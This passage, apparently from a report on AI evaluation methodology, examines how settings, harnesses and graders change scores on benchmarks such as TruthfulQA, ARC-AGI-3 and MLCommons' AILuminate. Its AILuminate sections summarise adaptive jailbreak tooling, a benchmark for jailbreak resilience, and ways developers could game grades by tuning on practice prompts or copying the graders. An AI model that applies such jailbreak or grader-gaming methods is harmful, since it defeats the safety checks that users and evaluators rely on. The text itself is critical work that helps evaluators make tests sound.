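min(N₊, N₋) / |C|

If A wins in 30 of 48 configurations, loses in 16 and ties in 2, the flip rate is 16/48, or 0.33, meaning that a third of the configurations reverse the majority result. A rate of zero means that no configuration in the set reverses the order, and the highest possible rate is 0.5.

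Two laboratories that pick different configurations at random find opposite winners with a probability of 2 × 30 × 16 / (48 × 47), or about 0.43, which is higher than the flip rate.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Flip rate for the least stable pair | Rankings reached, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Popular misconceptions | 0.479 | 5 |
| BBQ | Social stereotypes | 0.438 | 4 |
| ToxiGen | Recognising implicit hate speech | 0.354 | 5 |
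| XSTest | Refusing harmless requests | 0.292 | 6 |
| CrowS-Pairs (12 configurations) | Social stereotypes | 0.250 | 3 |

On XSTest, an evaluator could produce all six possible rankings of three models by choosing the settings. All of the settings had some basis in common practice, so a developer could get the ranking it wanted without doing anything that looked strange.

Mixing two scoring methods accounts for part of this. On TruthfulQA, all 12 configurations that compare probabilities rank the models in the same order, but the highest flip rate among configurations that use written answers is still 0.361. On ToxiGen, using only the configurations that compare probabilities gives a flip rate of 0.417, higher than for the full set. Agreeing on a scoring method would therefore help with some benchmarks but not others.

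The flip rate also counts a lead of one question as much as a lead of 20 points, so two equally good models could have a rate close to 0.5 even if the settings barely affected their scores. In this experiment the settings had large effects, with Qwen's score on TruthfulQA ranging from 14.0% to 69.3%.

*SafetyRepro* is a preprint, and its evidence is narrow. It covers three small open models, about 300 items per benchmark, and configurations that Li and colleagues chose by hand. To run the main experiment on ordinary hardware, they compressed the models' weights to 4 bits each. When they repeated some configurations at 16 bits, the median score changed by 1.7 points and the order of the models stayed the same in 17 of 18 cases, but one score changed by 20.7 points.

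Larger models may be less sensitive on some of the benchmarks. Li and colleagues reran four configurations with a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen and a 34-billion-parameter version of Yi. On XSTest, the range between Qwen's highest and lowest scores shrank from 34.6 points to 6.8, and Yi's from 13.9 to 2.0. On TruthfulQA, both ranges grew. Applying the flip rates to the far larger models that developers describe in system cards would be risky, and the experiment did not test agents or attempts to get around a model's safeguards.

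An early version of the experiment's software had an error much like the one in the 2024 pilot. It cut off the end of long prompts, where the question was, so the model sometimes received only the worked examples. After Li and colleagues fixed this and seven other faults and reran everything, individual scores changed by up to 51 points.

### The guidance that followed

In February 2026, the institutes' network, by then called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, drew on its members' experience to publish a list of points they agreed on. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* includes the principle that evaluators should explain their methods well enough for others to replicate the results, but it leaves open how much they should share when a test concerns dangerous abilities.

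NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), dated 13 February, describes the consensus as reflecting many of the efforts of NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. One of these efforts was NIST AI 800-2, a guide to automated benchmark tests that the centre had recently released as a draft for public comment. The Network's own guide, completed in July 2026, builds on NIST AI 800-2 and still links to the initial public draft.

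UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) presents the July document as a way to make evaluations more comparable. Its rule that grading stays the same while prompts may vary with the purpose fits the 2024 pilot fairly well. The institutes needed the same parser on GSM8K, but they could use different prompts on SQuAD2.0 as long as nobody read the three scores as measurements of the same thing. People still disagree about how far an evaluator may tailor the harness to a model, most visibly over the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark.

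Grading and prompting can't always be separated, though. Inspect can compare the letters A to D only if the prompt contains lettered options, so the scoring method determines part of the prompt. A token limit is a generation setting and may in principle vary, but on GSM8K it helped to produce a wrong score. Using the same grader for every model doesn't make the grading comparable if the grader makes more mistakes on one model's outputs than on another's. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore asks evaluators to check grader models against human judgements on a representative sample and to keep the grader's logs along with those of the tested model.

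When evaluators tailor prompts, the Network wants them to divide the items into three non-overlapping groups: two to five items to examine closely, 70% to 80% for trying out prompts and settings, and the remaining 20% to 30% for calculating the published score. This prevents a team from adjusting the prompt to suit the items used for the final score.

Dividing the benchmark makes the score less precise. For a model that scores 70% on a 500-item benchmark, keeping only 100 to 150 items for the final score raises the standard error from about 2 percentage points to between 3.7 and 4.6. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of items matters more. If a benchmark has no official division, evaluators have to make their own, and two institutes that divide it differently will publish scores on different items. They could avoid this by agreeing on the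 division beforehand, even for a private test, if both hold the items.

Private tests are harder to share. The three institutes found Singapore's error on GSM8K, a public benchmark, because each could read the others' code and transcripts. Canada's institute, in a post that UK AISI summarises, argues for as much openness as possible about a test's purpose and method, but would withhold dangerous datasets and details of successful attacks on safeguards. Institutes could exchange such material among themselves under an agreement. A developer that tests only its own model on its own private items has no second set of transcripts to compare, so a parser that misses 6% of the correct answers could go unnoticed.

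## ARC-AGI-3: one model, two harnesses, two scores

The institutes' guidance lets prompts and settings vary with the purpose of a test, as long as the grading stays the same. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that makes reasoning tests, published results that show how much scores can still differ. It ran GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship model, on the same withheld puzzles in two harnesses, with the same scoring rule. Astra's best score was 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in the other.

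### The games and the scoring rule

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small puzzle games. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes a 64 by 64 grid with cells in up to 16 colours. At each turn the player presses one of a few keys or selects a cell, and nothing moves between turns. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or what counts as winning. Each game has at least six levels, and in the later ones the player has to combine what they learned earlier.

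The foundation tested each game on about ten members of the public and kept it only if at least two of them finished it. People can solve 100% of the games in this sense, but individual players completed every level in only 145 (42%) of the 342 plays of public games listed in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*.

The metric compares the number of moves with a human baseline. If the baseline for a level is h moves and the agent takes a, then

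level score = (h / a)², up to a cap

so an agent that needs twice as many moves gets 25%. An unfinished level scores zero. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. Suppose an agent matches the baseline on the first two of six levels, takes twice as many moves on the third and then gets stuck. Its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 3 × 0.25) / 21, or 18%, although it finished half the levels. The benchmark score is the average over all games. Only moves in the game count, so an agent can think for as long as it likes between them.

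Anyone can play 25 of the games. ARC Prize uses 55 "semi-private" games to test companies' models over an API, under agreements that the companies keep no data, and reserves another 55 for a competition. *Schema* (2026) explains that outside researchers work with the public games because neither withheld set is generally open to academics. Scores on the public games prove little by themselves, since ARC Prize released a program that gets 100% on them by replaying human moves. ARC Prize keeps these scores off its official leaderboard. It has also given conflicting accounts of the public games' difficulty. Its paper calls them easier than the withheld games, while its testing policy says they are harder than the semi-private set.

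In April 2026, a few weeks after the launch, ARC Prize changed the formula's human baseline from the second-best player on each level to the median player, because a lucky early choice could decide the old baseline. It also raised the cap from 100% to 115%, so that one poor level no longer ruled out a perfect total. If the second-best player took 20 moves, the median player 30 and the agent 60, the new baseline raises the agent's score for that level from 11% to 25% with no change in how it played.

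The new formula raised the launch score of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from 0.25% to 0.50%, moving it from third place to first. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had led with 0.37%. A score of 0.50% amounts to about a quarter of one game out of 55. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) records the new formula and new version codes for several games. The benchmark is still called ARC-AGI-3, so a reader needs the date of a score to know which formula produced it.

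Terminal-Bench's rule would require regrading old runs after a change like this, which is easy when the logs contain the number of moves. But to save money, ARC Prize stops an agent that has used five times the human number of moves on a level. If that limit rises with the baseline, no one can tell from the old logs what a stopped agent would have done with the extra moves.

### Astra's twelve runs

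ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six levels of reasoning effort in each harness. Costs are rounded to the nearest $100:

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Gap in points | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,300 | $18,100 |
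| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The two headline scores come from different rows. Within a row, the gap between harnesses is smallest at maximum effort and largest at low effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scores 34 points higher in the adapter with no reasoning than in the Standard harness with maximum reasoning.

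ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, not an average of several. If the 55 games are treated as a sample from a larger population, the standard error of the 62.7% score could be as high as 6.5 percentage points. Chance could easily account for the difference between the top two rows of the Standard column, but not for the difference between the columns.

ARC Prize compares companies using the Standard harness, which gives every model the same minimal interface. It uses a separate harness, the Provider Adapter, to measure how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it.

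### What the Standard harness throws away

OpenAI had described the cause five weeks earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had officially scored 7.8%, which puzzled the company because the same model had finished a Pokémon game.

Models like Sol write out private reasoning before they reply, and the official harness deleted that reasoning after every move. Sol still had its past moves and the short notes in its replies, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again at each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, that limit holds only about 42 grids, while some levels take people 50 moves.

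OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the reasoning from turn to turn, and instead of deleting old messages it used compaction, in which the system summarises a long conversation and continues from the summary. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. The Provider Adapter also keeps the reasoning and uses compaction for Astra.

The bottom rows of the table fit this explanation. In the Standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low reasoning. With private reasoning switched off, a model has to do any reasoning in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. At low effort, it can reason privately, and the harness then deletes that reasoning. If this explains the gap, the Standard score depends partly on how much of its reasoning a model puts in its visible replies.

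### The case for each kind of harness

ARC Prize has good reason to distrust tailored harnesses. Before the launch, it had researchers build harnesses when they could see only three of the games. One harness, from Duke University, raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0.0% with or without it. The harness evidently contained a strategy that suited the first game, so the 97.1% reflects the researchers' ingenuity as well as the model's ability. ARC Prize doesn't normally verify its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, which lists a system called Tycho at 100% on the public games.

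The Provider Adapter, though, contains nothing specific to puzzle games, and OpenAI uses the same two settings in ChatGPT and its coding product. Strands Agents, which makes general software for running agents, claims that Anthropic's Opus 5 scores 99.95% in Strands Agents' ordinary harness, presumably on the public games. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a verified score of 30.2%. The vendor's claim is weak evidence, but it suggests that a minimal harness lowers scores for other developers' models as well as OpenAI's.

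A better argument against the adapter is that it differs for each company. If OpenAI's model uses OpenAI's memory features and Google's model uses Google's, the difference in their scores partly reflects the difference in those features. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied to OpenAI that its standardised approach is the fair way to compare models.

But using the same harness for every model disadvantages some more than others. OpenAI trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, so deleting it hurts them more than it would hurt a model that puts its plans in its replies. *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites an experiment in which models tuned on the records of one harness lost as much as 29 points when moved to another, while untuned models varied far less. A common harness can therefore favour a developer that trained its models on a similar one.

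ARC Prize also wants people and models to take the test under the same conditions. People remember what they were thinking one move ago, so the adapter seems closer to the human test in this respect. ARC Prize responds that the Standard harness supplies all the information needed, and that a future general intelligence should manage by taking its own notes. That is a legitimate thing to test, but it means the 62.7% score measures note-taking as well as puzzle-solving.

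For safety tests, the case for tailoring is stronger because the two kinds of error have different consequences. If a developer adds safeguards when a model scores above 80% on a hacking test, and the harness matters as much as it did here, the developer would release the model with safeguards after testing it in the tailored harness but without them after testing it in the common one. A criminal who buys access to the model can switch on both settings, so a low score is reassuring only if the testers made a serious attempt to get a high one.

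Even the best score found is a lower bound on what the model can do, since a better harness may exist. A developer that searches harder for one also makes its model look more dangerous than a rival's. Decisions about safeguards should be based on the highest score from any harness, but comparing developers still requires running their models under shared conditions.

### How much harnesses matter elsewhere

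Scores from different harnesses may sometimes be comparable, despite the gap of at least 36 points on ARC-AGI-3. *What Does a Harness Buy?* found much smaller effects when it ran seven models on SWE-bench Verified in three production harnesses, Claude Code, OpenCode and the very simple mini-SWE-agent. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harnesses changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as in the control, which reran the same harness.

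The same number of changed outcomes can produce different scores. Thirteen per cent of 45 is about six tasks. If three change from fail to pass and three from pass to fail, the score stays the same, but if all six change in the same direction, it moves by 13 points. The study therefore also compared pass rates. On most of the other tasks in the benchmark, 8 of 12 differences in pass rate between two harnesses were within 5 points, and Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent were 0.2 points apart on average. No harness was best for all seven models.

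There were exceptions. OpenCode trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points with one Qwen model and led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with a DeepSeek model on the hardest tasks. The study had also switched off internet access after finding that the DeepSeek and Qwen models had fetched the published fix in 71% of early attempts with access.

Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026) seem to have found the opposite in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*. They tested six versions of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on the same benchmark in four harnesses. The average solve rate was 2.14% in Aider and 9.27% in OpenHands, more than four times as high. Each average covers up to 6,000 attempts, so the difference isn't noise. The six versions differed by only 0.91 percentage points.

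Differences between the two studies mostly resolve the conflict. Le and colleagues compared versions of a single model that differ only in their training, so naturally the harness mattered more than the version. The models in *What Does a Harness Buy?* came from several companies and solved between 10 and 38 of the 45 hardest tasks, a far wider range than any harness produced. The 7.1-point gap between Aider and OpenHands is also no larger than the exceptions in the other study. It looks large because the model solves so few tasks in any harness. A weak model may also struggle more with unfamiliar tools, but this is a guess because the studies used different harnesses.

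Neither study used a harness that deletes the model's memory as it works. Claude Code and OpenCode summarise long conversations, while the simple harness keeps everything and ends the attempt when the space runs out. Large losses tend to have an identifiable cause. OpenCode's lower score with the Qwen model coincided with replies that were cut off at a length limit and that OpenCode didn't continue. *What Does a Harness Buy?* also cites a comparison in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. Among harnesses that work properly, the choice seems to matter little for most strong models on coding tasks, but a harness that loses something the model needs can lower its score by tens of points. A team with a private safety test should probably check for cut-off replies and missing history before trying more harnesses.

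A developer's own harness also isn't always the best one for its model. *scBench-Long* (Diks, Yang et al., 2026) tested agents on 21 cell biology problems, three times each. Opus 4.8 passed 25.4% of runs in Anthropic's Claude Code and 20.6% in a harness called PI. GPT-5.4 did better in PI, where it passed 6 of 63 runs (9.5%), than in OpenAI's Codex, where it passed 2 (3.2%). The confidence intervals for the two harnesses overlap for both models.

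### Reporting both scores

ARC Prize now lists both kinds of result on its leaderboard and labels them. This is better than choosing one, because the Standard scores can be compared across companies, and the difference between a model's two scores shows how much its performance depends on the software around it.

However, the harness labels get dropped when the scores are reported. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the score as 99.9%, and news coverage compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW admits that it made the same comparison. In the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, a gain of 55 points rather than 92.

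Even within one column, the conditions don't always match. Opus 5 ran only at high effort, because ARC Prize had little time to test it. The closest comparison for its 30.2% is Astra's 54.8%, but "high" may not mean the same amount of reasoning at both companies. In the adapter column, Astra's scores are all above 96%, so a second model with 99% would be impossible to rank against it.

The two scores also don't show which setting caused the gain. The adapter keeps the reasoning and summarises the history, and a run with only one of these would show how much each contributes. If most of the gain came from keeping the reasoning, ARC Prize could consider adding that to the common harness for every model whose API allows it.

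### What a fixed budget adds

Even with a common harness, a developer can raise its score by using more compute. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the first ARC-AGI benchmark within a $10,000 limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. Without the limit, a rival that scored 80% could have ranked above or below o3, depending on which run OpenAI published.

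ARC Prize's policy still caps each run at $10,000, but all twelve of Astra's runs cost more. The *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* says that ARC Prize marks incomplete results as failures. If ARC Prize had stopped each run at the cap and marked the remaining games this way, the headline scores would have been about 24% and 53%, assuming that every game costs the same. The scores would then have depended on price as well as puzzle-solving. Computing prices also fall, so the same limit buys more next year.

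A token limit doesn't allow every model the same amount of text, because companies divide text into tokens differently. A time limit favours fast servers, as on Terminal-Bench. The competition avoids both problems by running every entry offline on one graphics processor for nine hours, but this excludes closed models. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) lists the competition results separately from API runs with no such limit.

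A limit on moves is the most portable, because a move in the game is the same for every model and for people. Stopping an agent at five times the human number of moves has little effect on its score for that level, since finishing any later would have earned less than 4%. It can reduce the overall score more, because the agent never reaches the later levels, which carry the most weight.

A fixed budget doesn't remove the effect of the harness either. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, the most expensive harness cost 3 to 4 times as much as the cheapest for one model and under 10% more for others, so a spending limit would penalise some model-harness pairings much more than others. Recording the cost and outcome of each task and publishing the score at several budgets is more informative. For a dangerous ability, the relevant budget is what an attacker could afford, which may be far more than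 a non-profit can spend on a test.

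## AILuminate: a safety benchmark with hidden prompts

The choice of harness matters much less when a test consists of one message and one reply, as in AILuminate, a safety benchmark for chatbots that MLCommons launched in December 2024. AILuminate is probably the fullest attempt so far to apply the fixed-test design to safety. MLCommons, a non-profit that grew out of a group measuring the speed of machine learning systems, runs every official test, gives each chatbot the same hidden prompts, and grades all the replies with the same software.

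### Twelve hazards and 24,000 prompts

Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, sort the hazards into three groups:

- Physical: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons
- Non-physical: non-violent crimes, hate, privacy, defamation and intellectual property
- Contextual: sexual content, and specialised advice on health, money, law or elections

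A written standard defines a violation for each hazard. For most crimes, a reply may describe the act but may not enable, encourage or endorse it. General knowledge is allowed, but assembling scattered facts into a plan of action is not. For specialised advice, the standard requires only a disclaimer, so wrong medical advice passes if it tells the user to see a doctor.

MLCommons hired three companies to write the prompts. Some prompts ask directly for something harmful, and others use a simple pretext, such as saying that the user is an AI safety researcher. None represents an expert attacker who adapts each message to the model's last reply.

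MLCommons drew two sets of 12,000 prompts at random from the same pool, each with 1,000 prompts per hazard. Developers can practise on one set, and the official test uses the other, which stays secret. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* calls the practice set public, but only 10% of it is free to download, and developers have to request the rest.

Because the draw was random, a system should score about the same on both sets. If 2% of its replies are violations, the simple formula gives each score a standard error of 0.13 percentage points. Chance therefore can't explain a difference between 1% on the practice set and 2% on the hidden set. The most likely explanation is that the developer tuned the system on the practice prompts. However, the comparison can't detect tuning to the three companies' writing style, because the hidden prompts have the same style.

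### From a prompt to a verdict

An official test goes like this:

1. MLCommons fixes the system under test. This means the whole path from prompt to reply, including the model, its hidden instructions, the temperature and any filters.
2. A program called ModelBench sends the hidden prompts one at a time and records the replies. It needs no access to the system's code or weights.
3. ModelBench passes each prompt and reply to a set of grader models, which label the reply as violating or not.
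4. It calculates the share of violating replies and compares this with the share for a reference system.
5. MLCommons publishes one overall grade and one for each hazard.

The first step covers settings that a container does not control. If a developer changes the hidden instructions or adds a filter, MLCommons treats the result as a different system, and the developer may not advertise the old grade for it.

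Several language models grade the replies together, partly so that no developer's own model decides the result. Some are open models that MLCommons trained further for this task, and others are general models given special instructions. For the training data, two companies had people label chatbots' replies to practice prompts. Three people judged each reply, and the majority judgment became its label.

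Each grader gives a probability that the reply is safe or unsafe. MLCommons measures the grader's uncertainty by the entropy of these probabilities:

H = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

where c is "safe" or "unsafe". A grader that is 90% sure has an entropy of 0.33, and one that is 60% sure has 0.67. A threshold on this number makes the grader stricter or more lenient. For example, MLCommons could count a doubtful "safe" as "unsafe". Ghosh and colleagues don't disclose the actual threshold, the choice of models or the rule for combining their verdicts. A developer that had the graders could install them as a filter and get a perfect score without being perfectly safe.

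### A grade relative to a moving reference

The score S is the percentage of replies that violate the standard. The grade mostly depends on a ratio:

S* = S(system) / S(reference)

| Grade | Condition |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% violating replies |
| Very Good | Ratio of 0.5 or less |
| Good | Ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 |
| Fair | Ratio from 1.5 to just under 3 |
| Poor | Ratio of 3 or more |

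MLCommons sets the reference using the two safest "accessible" systems, meaning those with fairly open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters. The reference score is the worse of their scores. This ensures that at least two accessible systems get Good or better, so a high grade never requires a huge or closed model.

Suppose that 2.4% of a system's replies are violations, or 288 of 12,000. If the reference is 2%, the system's ratio is 1.2 and its grade is Good. If better small models then lower the reference to 1%, the same replies give a ratio of 2.4 and the grade drops to Fair. The system would then need fewer than 180 violations to get Good again.

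Ghosh and colleagues intend the reference to improve over time, so that expectations rise with the state of the art. This makes sense for a buyer choosing between today's products. But if a product is graded Good one year and Fair in a later year, the grades don't show whether it became less safe or its competitors became safer. Publishing the percentage next to the grade would let readers tell which happened, if the prompts and graders stayed the same.

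If the reference systems change too, MLCommons could rerun the old ones on the new version, because their weights are open. Organisers can do the same with the programs stored on TIRA. Results from two small models would be weak evidence for converting the scores of large ones, but they would be a start.

### Which systems have grades

The English results in MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* cover 15 systems, all from 2024:

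| Grade | Systems |
|---|---|
| Very Good | Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemma 2 9b, Microsoft's Phi 3.5 MoE |
| Good | Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and 8b, Microsoft's Phi 3.5 Mini, Mistral Large and Ministral 8B with moderation |
| Fair | Mistral Large and Ministral 8B without moderation |
| Poor | OLMo 7b |

OLMo comes from a non-profit, and MLCommons included it as an older, less safety-tuned control. The two Mistral models each appear twice, with and without a filter on their output, and the filter raised both from Fair to Good. Anyone who quoted a grade for "Mistral Large" without saying whether the filter was used could therefore be off by one grade.

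The grades are coarse. The violation rates of two Good systems can differ by a factor of nearly three, while a system with 1.49 times the reference violation rate earns Good and one with 1.51 times earns Fair. The table therefore can't show whether GPT-4o was safer than Llama 3.1 8b, since both were graded Good.

The table also suggests that the reference could change suddenly. Gemma 2 9b is the only accessible system in it graded Very Good. If the reference came from these 15 systems, it was the second-best accessible system, which had at least twice Gemma's share of violations. In that case, one more small open model as safe as Gemma would have cut the reference by half or more. Every Good system with a ratio of 0.75 or higher would have fallen to Fair or below because of another company's release.

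MLCommons lists only three systems for French. Gemma 2 9b drops to Good, Mistral Large with moderation rises to Very Good, and Phi 3.5 Mini stays at Good. Systems from xAI, Tencent and Nvidia qualified for testing but are missing. Their developers either prohibit benchmarking or asked MLCommons to omit the results, and developers have the most reason to ask when they expect a bad grade.

A trial version in Chinese covers 15 systems, of which 3 got Very Good, 10 Good and 2 Fair. MLCommons withheld the systems' names because the test was still in development, so these results can't be used to compare developers.

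In 2025, MLCommons announced a policy for keeping the results up to date that gives developers notice and a practice test before their systems appear in them. In June 2026, MLCommons still listed version 1.0 of the safety test on its benchmark page and described Hindi as in development.

### Rules on tuning and on old grades

The licence for the practice prompts forbids training on them. Ghosh and colleagues also discourage anything that raises the score without making the system correspondingly safer, such as studying the hazard topics and teaching the system to refuse questions about them. A developer that breaks the rules may lose the right to use the benchmark's name, face a public correction or receive a permanent ban.

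Training on the practice prompts is hard to separate from testing with them. MLCommons asks developers not to train on the practice set but also offers an offline practice test for use "during alignment", the stage at which developers train a model to behave safely. Presumably developers may use the prompts to measure progress but not train on them. Yet a developer that tries 30 versions of a model and keeps the one with the best practice score has also tuned the model to the test. The version 1.0 prompts have no canary data, which would have made training on them easier to detect.

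A developer that quotes a result from a retired version of AILuminate must call the result "obsolete" and state that nobody should use it for decisions about safety. Scientists may publish new results from a retired version only alongside results from the newest one.

MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* require a developer reporting a grade to state the system, the language, the benchmark's full name and version, and the date it retrieved the result. The developer may compare the grade only with official grades from the same version and language, and may not publish practice scores. These rules would have prevented most of the confusion over SWE-bench Verified.

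The rules depend on clear version numbers, but MLCommons' own pages use them inconsistently. Its FAQ describes a version 1.1 that covers English and French, while the French results are labeled 1.0. The ban on comparing versions also prevents misleading comparisons over time without providing a sound way to compare results over time.

### Errors of the grader models

Ghosh and colleagues consider grader mistakes the largest source of error they have observed. They accepted a high rate of false alarms to avoid missing harmful replies. They don't state either error rate in the text, but they warn that the uncertainty can span several grades.

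False alarms matter a great deal when violations are rare. Suppose the graders miss 10% of violating replies and wrongly flag 2% of harmless ones. If 1% of a system's replies are violations, the measured share is 0.9 × 1% + 0.02 × 99%, or about 2.9%, and about two thirds of the flagged replies are harmless.

Ghosh and colleagues answer that the reference system's score has the same bias, which greatly reduces the effect on grades. That is only partly right. The false alarms add nearly the same amount to every score, and adding the same amount to both halves of a ratio pushes it towards 1. With the error rates above:

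| System | True share | True ratio and grade | Measured share | Measured ratio and grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1.0% | 1.0, Good | 2.9% | 1.0, Good |
| Safer system | 0.2% | 0.2, Very Good | 2.2% | 0.8, Good |
| Less safe system | 4.0% | 4.0, Poor | 5.5% | 1.9, Fair |

The order is still correct, but a system with 20 times as many violations as another ends up only one grade below it. The top grade, Excellent, is affected most. It allows at most 12 violations in 12,000 replies, so 13 false alarms would keep a system with no real violations from getting it. No system in the 2024 results got Excellent.

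MLCommons also argues that the benchmark has enough prompts to limit the impact of false judgements. More prompts average out random errors, but they don't remove a consistent bias towards judging responses "unsafe", or the effects of differences in setup.

The bias might also differ between systems, and a common reference can't correct for that. For example, graders could wrongly flag more responses as unsafe from a chatbot that explains its refusals and discusses the topic than from one that refuses with a single stock sentence, which gives them little to misread.

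An appendix to the paper lists about fifty ways a benchmark can mislead its users and marks which safeguards MLCommons adopted. Few benchmarks publish such a list. It began with problems that the makers of the previous version had noticed and grew into a general method for rating benchmarks, which *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) describes. One entry describes the graders' rate of rejecting acceptable replies as low, but the main text describes the same rate as high.

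Human labels also have limits. MLCommons commissioned psychiatric experts at Stanford to look for dangerous replies about suicide that ordinary annotators might miss. If the annotators miss them, graders trained on their labels probably will too. In April, MLCommons (2026) acknowledged that every grader model has limits with ambiguous or culturally nuanced prompts. It announced a "dual-path review" of borderline cases and a qualification process for people who contribute prompts.

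### What single prompts leave out

AILuminate has 1,000 hidden prompts on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and high-yield explosive weapons. They test whether a chatbot gives an unskilled or moderately skilled user something dangerous in one reply. Measuring how much the system could help a trained chemist over several weeks is left to dangerous-capability tests. A good grade on this hazard could mean that the model refuses well, or that it knows too little to violate the standard.

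Peter Mattson of MLCommons defended the benchmark's scope in AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024), describing its subject as product safety, meaning hazards to users or from users, with a "near-term, practical" focus. That scope is reasonable for a company buying a chatbot, but it makes the grade a poor guide to whether a developer can safely release a model that works by itself for hours.

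The benchmark also doesn't measure usefulness. A system that refused every request would have no violations and could be rated Excellent. MLCommons acknowledges this but considers such a system an outlier. Systems that seem safe because they are unhelpful in less extreme ways may be more common. In the group's pilot tests with images, some open models seemed safe only because they had misunderstood the request.

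Attackers rarely stop after one attempt. The company PRISM Eval built a tool that rewrites a harmful prompt in response to the model's replies. In a preliminary study reported by Ghosh and colleagues, the effectiveness of the prompts rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. Methods that worked against one system were often less effective against another. Every system can be tested with the same fixed set of attacks, but those attacks may happen to exploit one system's weaknesses more than another's. An adaptive attacker finds each system's weaknesses, but the score then depends on the attacker's skill. The dispute over harnesses on ARC-AGI-3 involves the same tradeoff.

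In *AILuminate Security*, Goel, Parrish and colleagues introduce version 0.5 of an MLCommons benchmark for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a system to ignore its safeguards. MLCommons chose standard attacks for the benchmark, which compares a system's replies to ordinary harmful prompts with its replies under attack. MLCommons calls the difference the "Resilience Gap". According to its *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, 35 of 39 systems got a lower grade under attack, 29 by one grade and 6 by two. No system got a grade above Good.

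MLCommons reports on another page that none of the 39 systems scored as well under attack as in ordinary safety testing. Both statements can be true if the remaining four systems scored lower but kept the same grade.

The grade boundaries on the results page are 7.7%, 23.1% and 46.3% violating replies, which implies a reference rate of about 15.4%. A system could violate the standard in more than a fifth of its replies and still get Good. According to MLCommons, the ordinary prompts in the jailbreak test are the 1,200 that anyone can download. If a developer trained on them, its system would look safer before the attack, and the gap between its results with and without the attack would look wider. MLCommons anonymised all 39 systems and focused on open-weight models, so the jailbreak results can't yet be used to compare developers.

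There is no finished test for agents. MLCommons had planned to announce a timeline for one in 2025. By May 2026, MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* described a working group developing a standard for agents' reliability.

### Checking a secret test from outside

Unlike the tests in SWE-bench Verified, AILuminate's hidden prompts, its graders and the graders' training data are closed to outsiders. MLCommons gives developers only the final report, so they can't see which of their system's replies failed. It offers to investigate if the official grade differs significantly from the practice grade.

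Developers can learn more from MLCommons's online practice test, which uses the private graders and shows how they classified individual replies. A developer can find obvious grading mistakes and report them. It could also collect thousands of verdicts and train a model to imitate the graders, which the secrecy was meant to prevent. Independent researchers can study the public prompts and ModelBench's code, but the messaging rules forbid them to publish any scores they get from these as AILuminate results.

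Secrecy also makes it harder to rule out favouritism. Employees of Google, Meta, Nvidia and other AI companies helped design the benchmark. MLCommons replies that its directors have a legal duty to the organisation, that the design process was open and that several outside companies wrote the prompts. These are good safeguards for the design, but they don't let anyone check a particular grade.

Developers of closed models receive all 12,000 hidden prompts when MLCommons tests their systems through an API, and MLCommons has reserve prompts to rotate into the test. The 2026 enclave trial, which used unreleased AILuminate prompts with Google's Gemini model, was an attempt to avoid this exposure.

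MLCommons could allow more outside checking while keeping the prompts in use hidden. It owns the prompts and has reserved the right to publish them. When it retires a version, it could release that version's prompts, each system's replies and the graders' verdicts, leaving out the most dangerous material. Researchers could then have people regrade a sample and calculate the graders' error rate for each developer's system. The grades would be obsolete by then, but the error rates would help show how far to trust the next version's grades.

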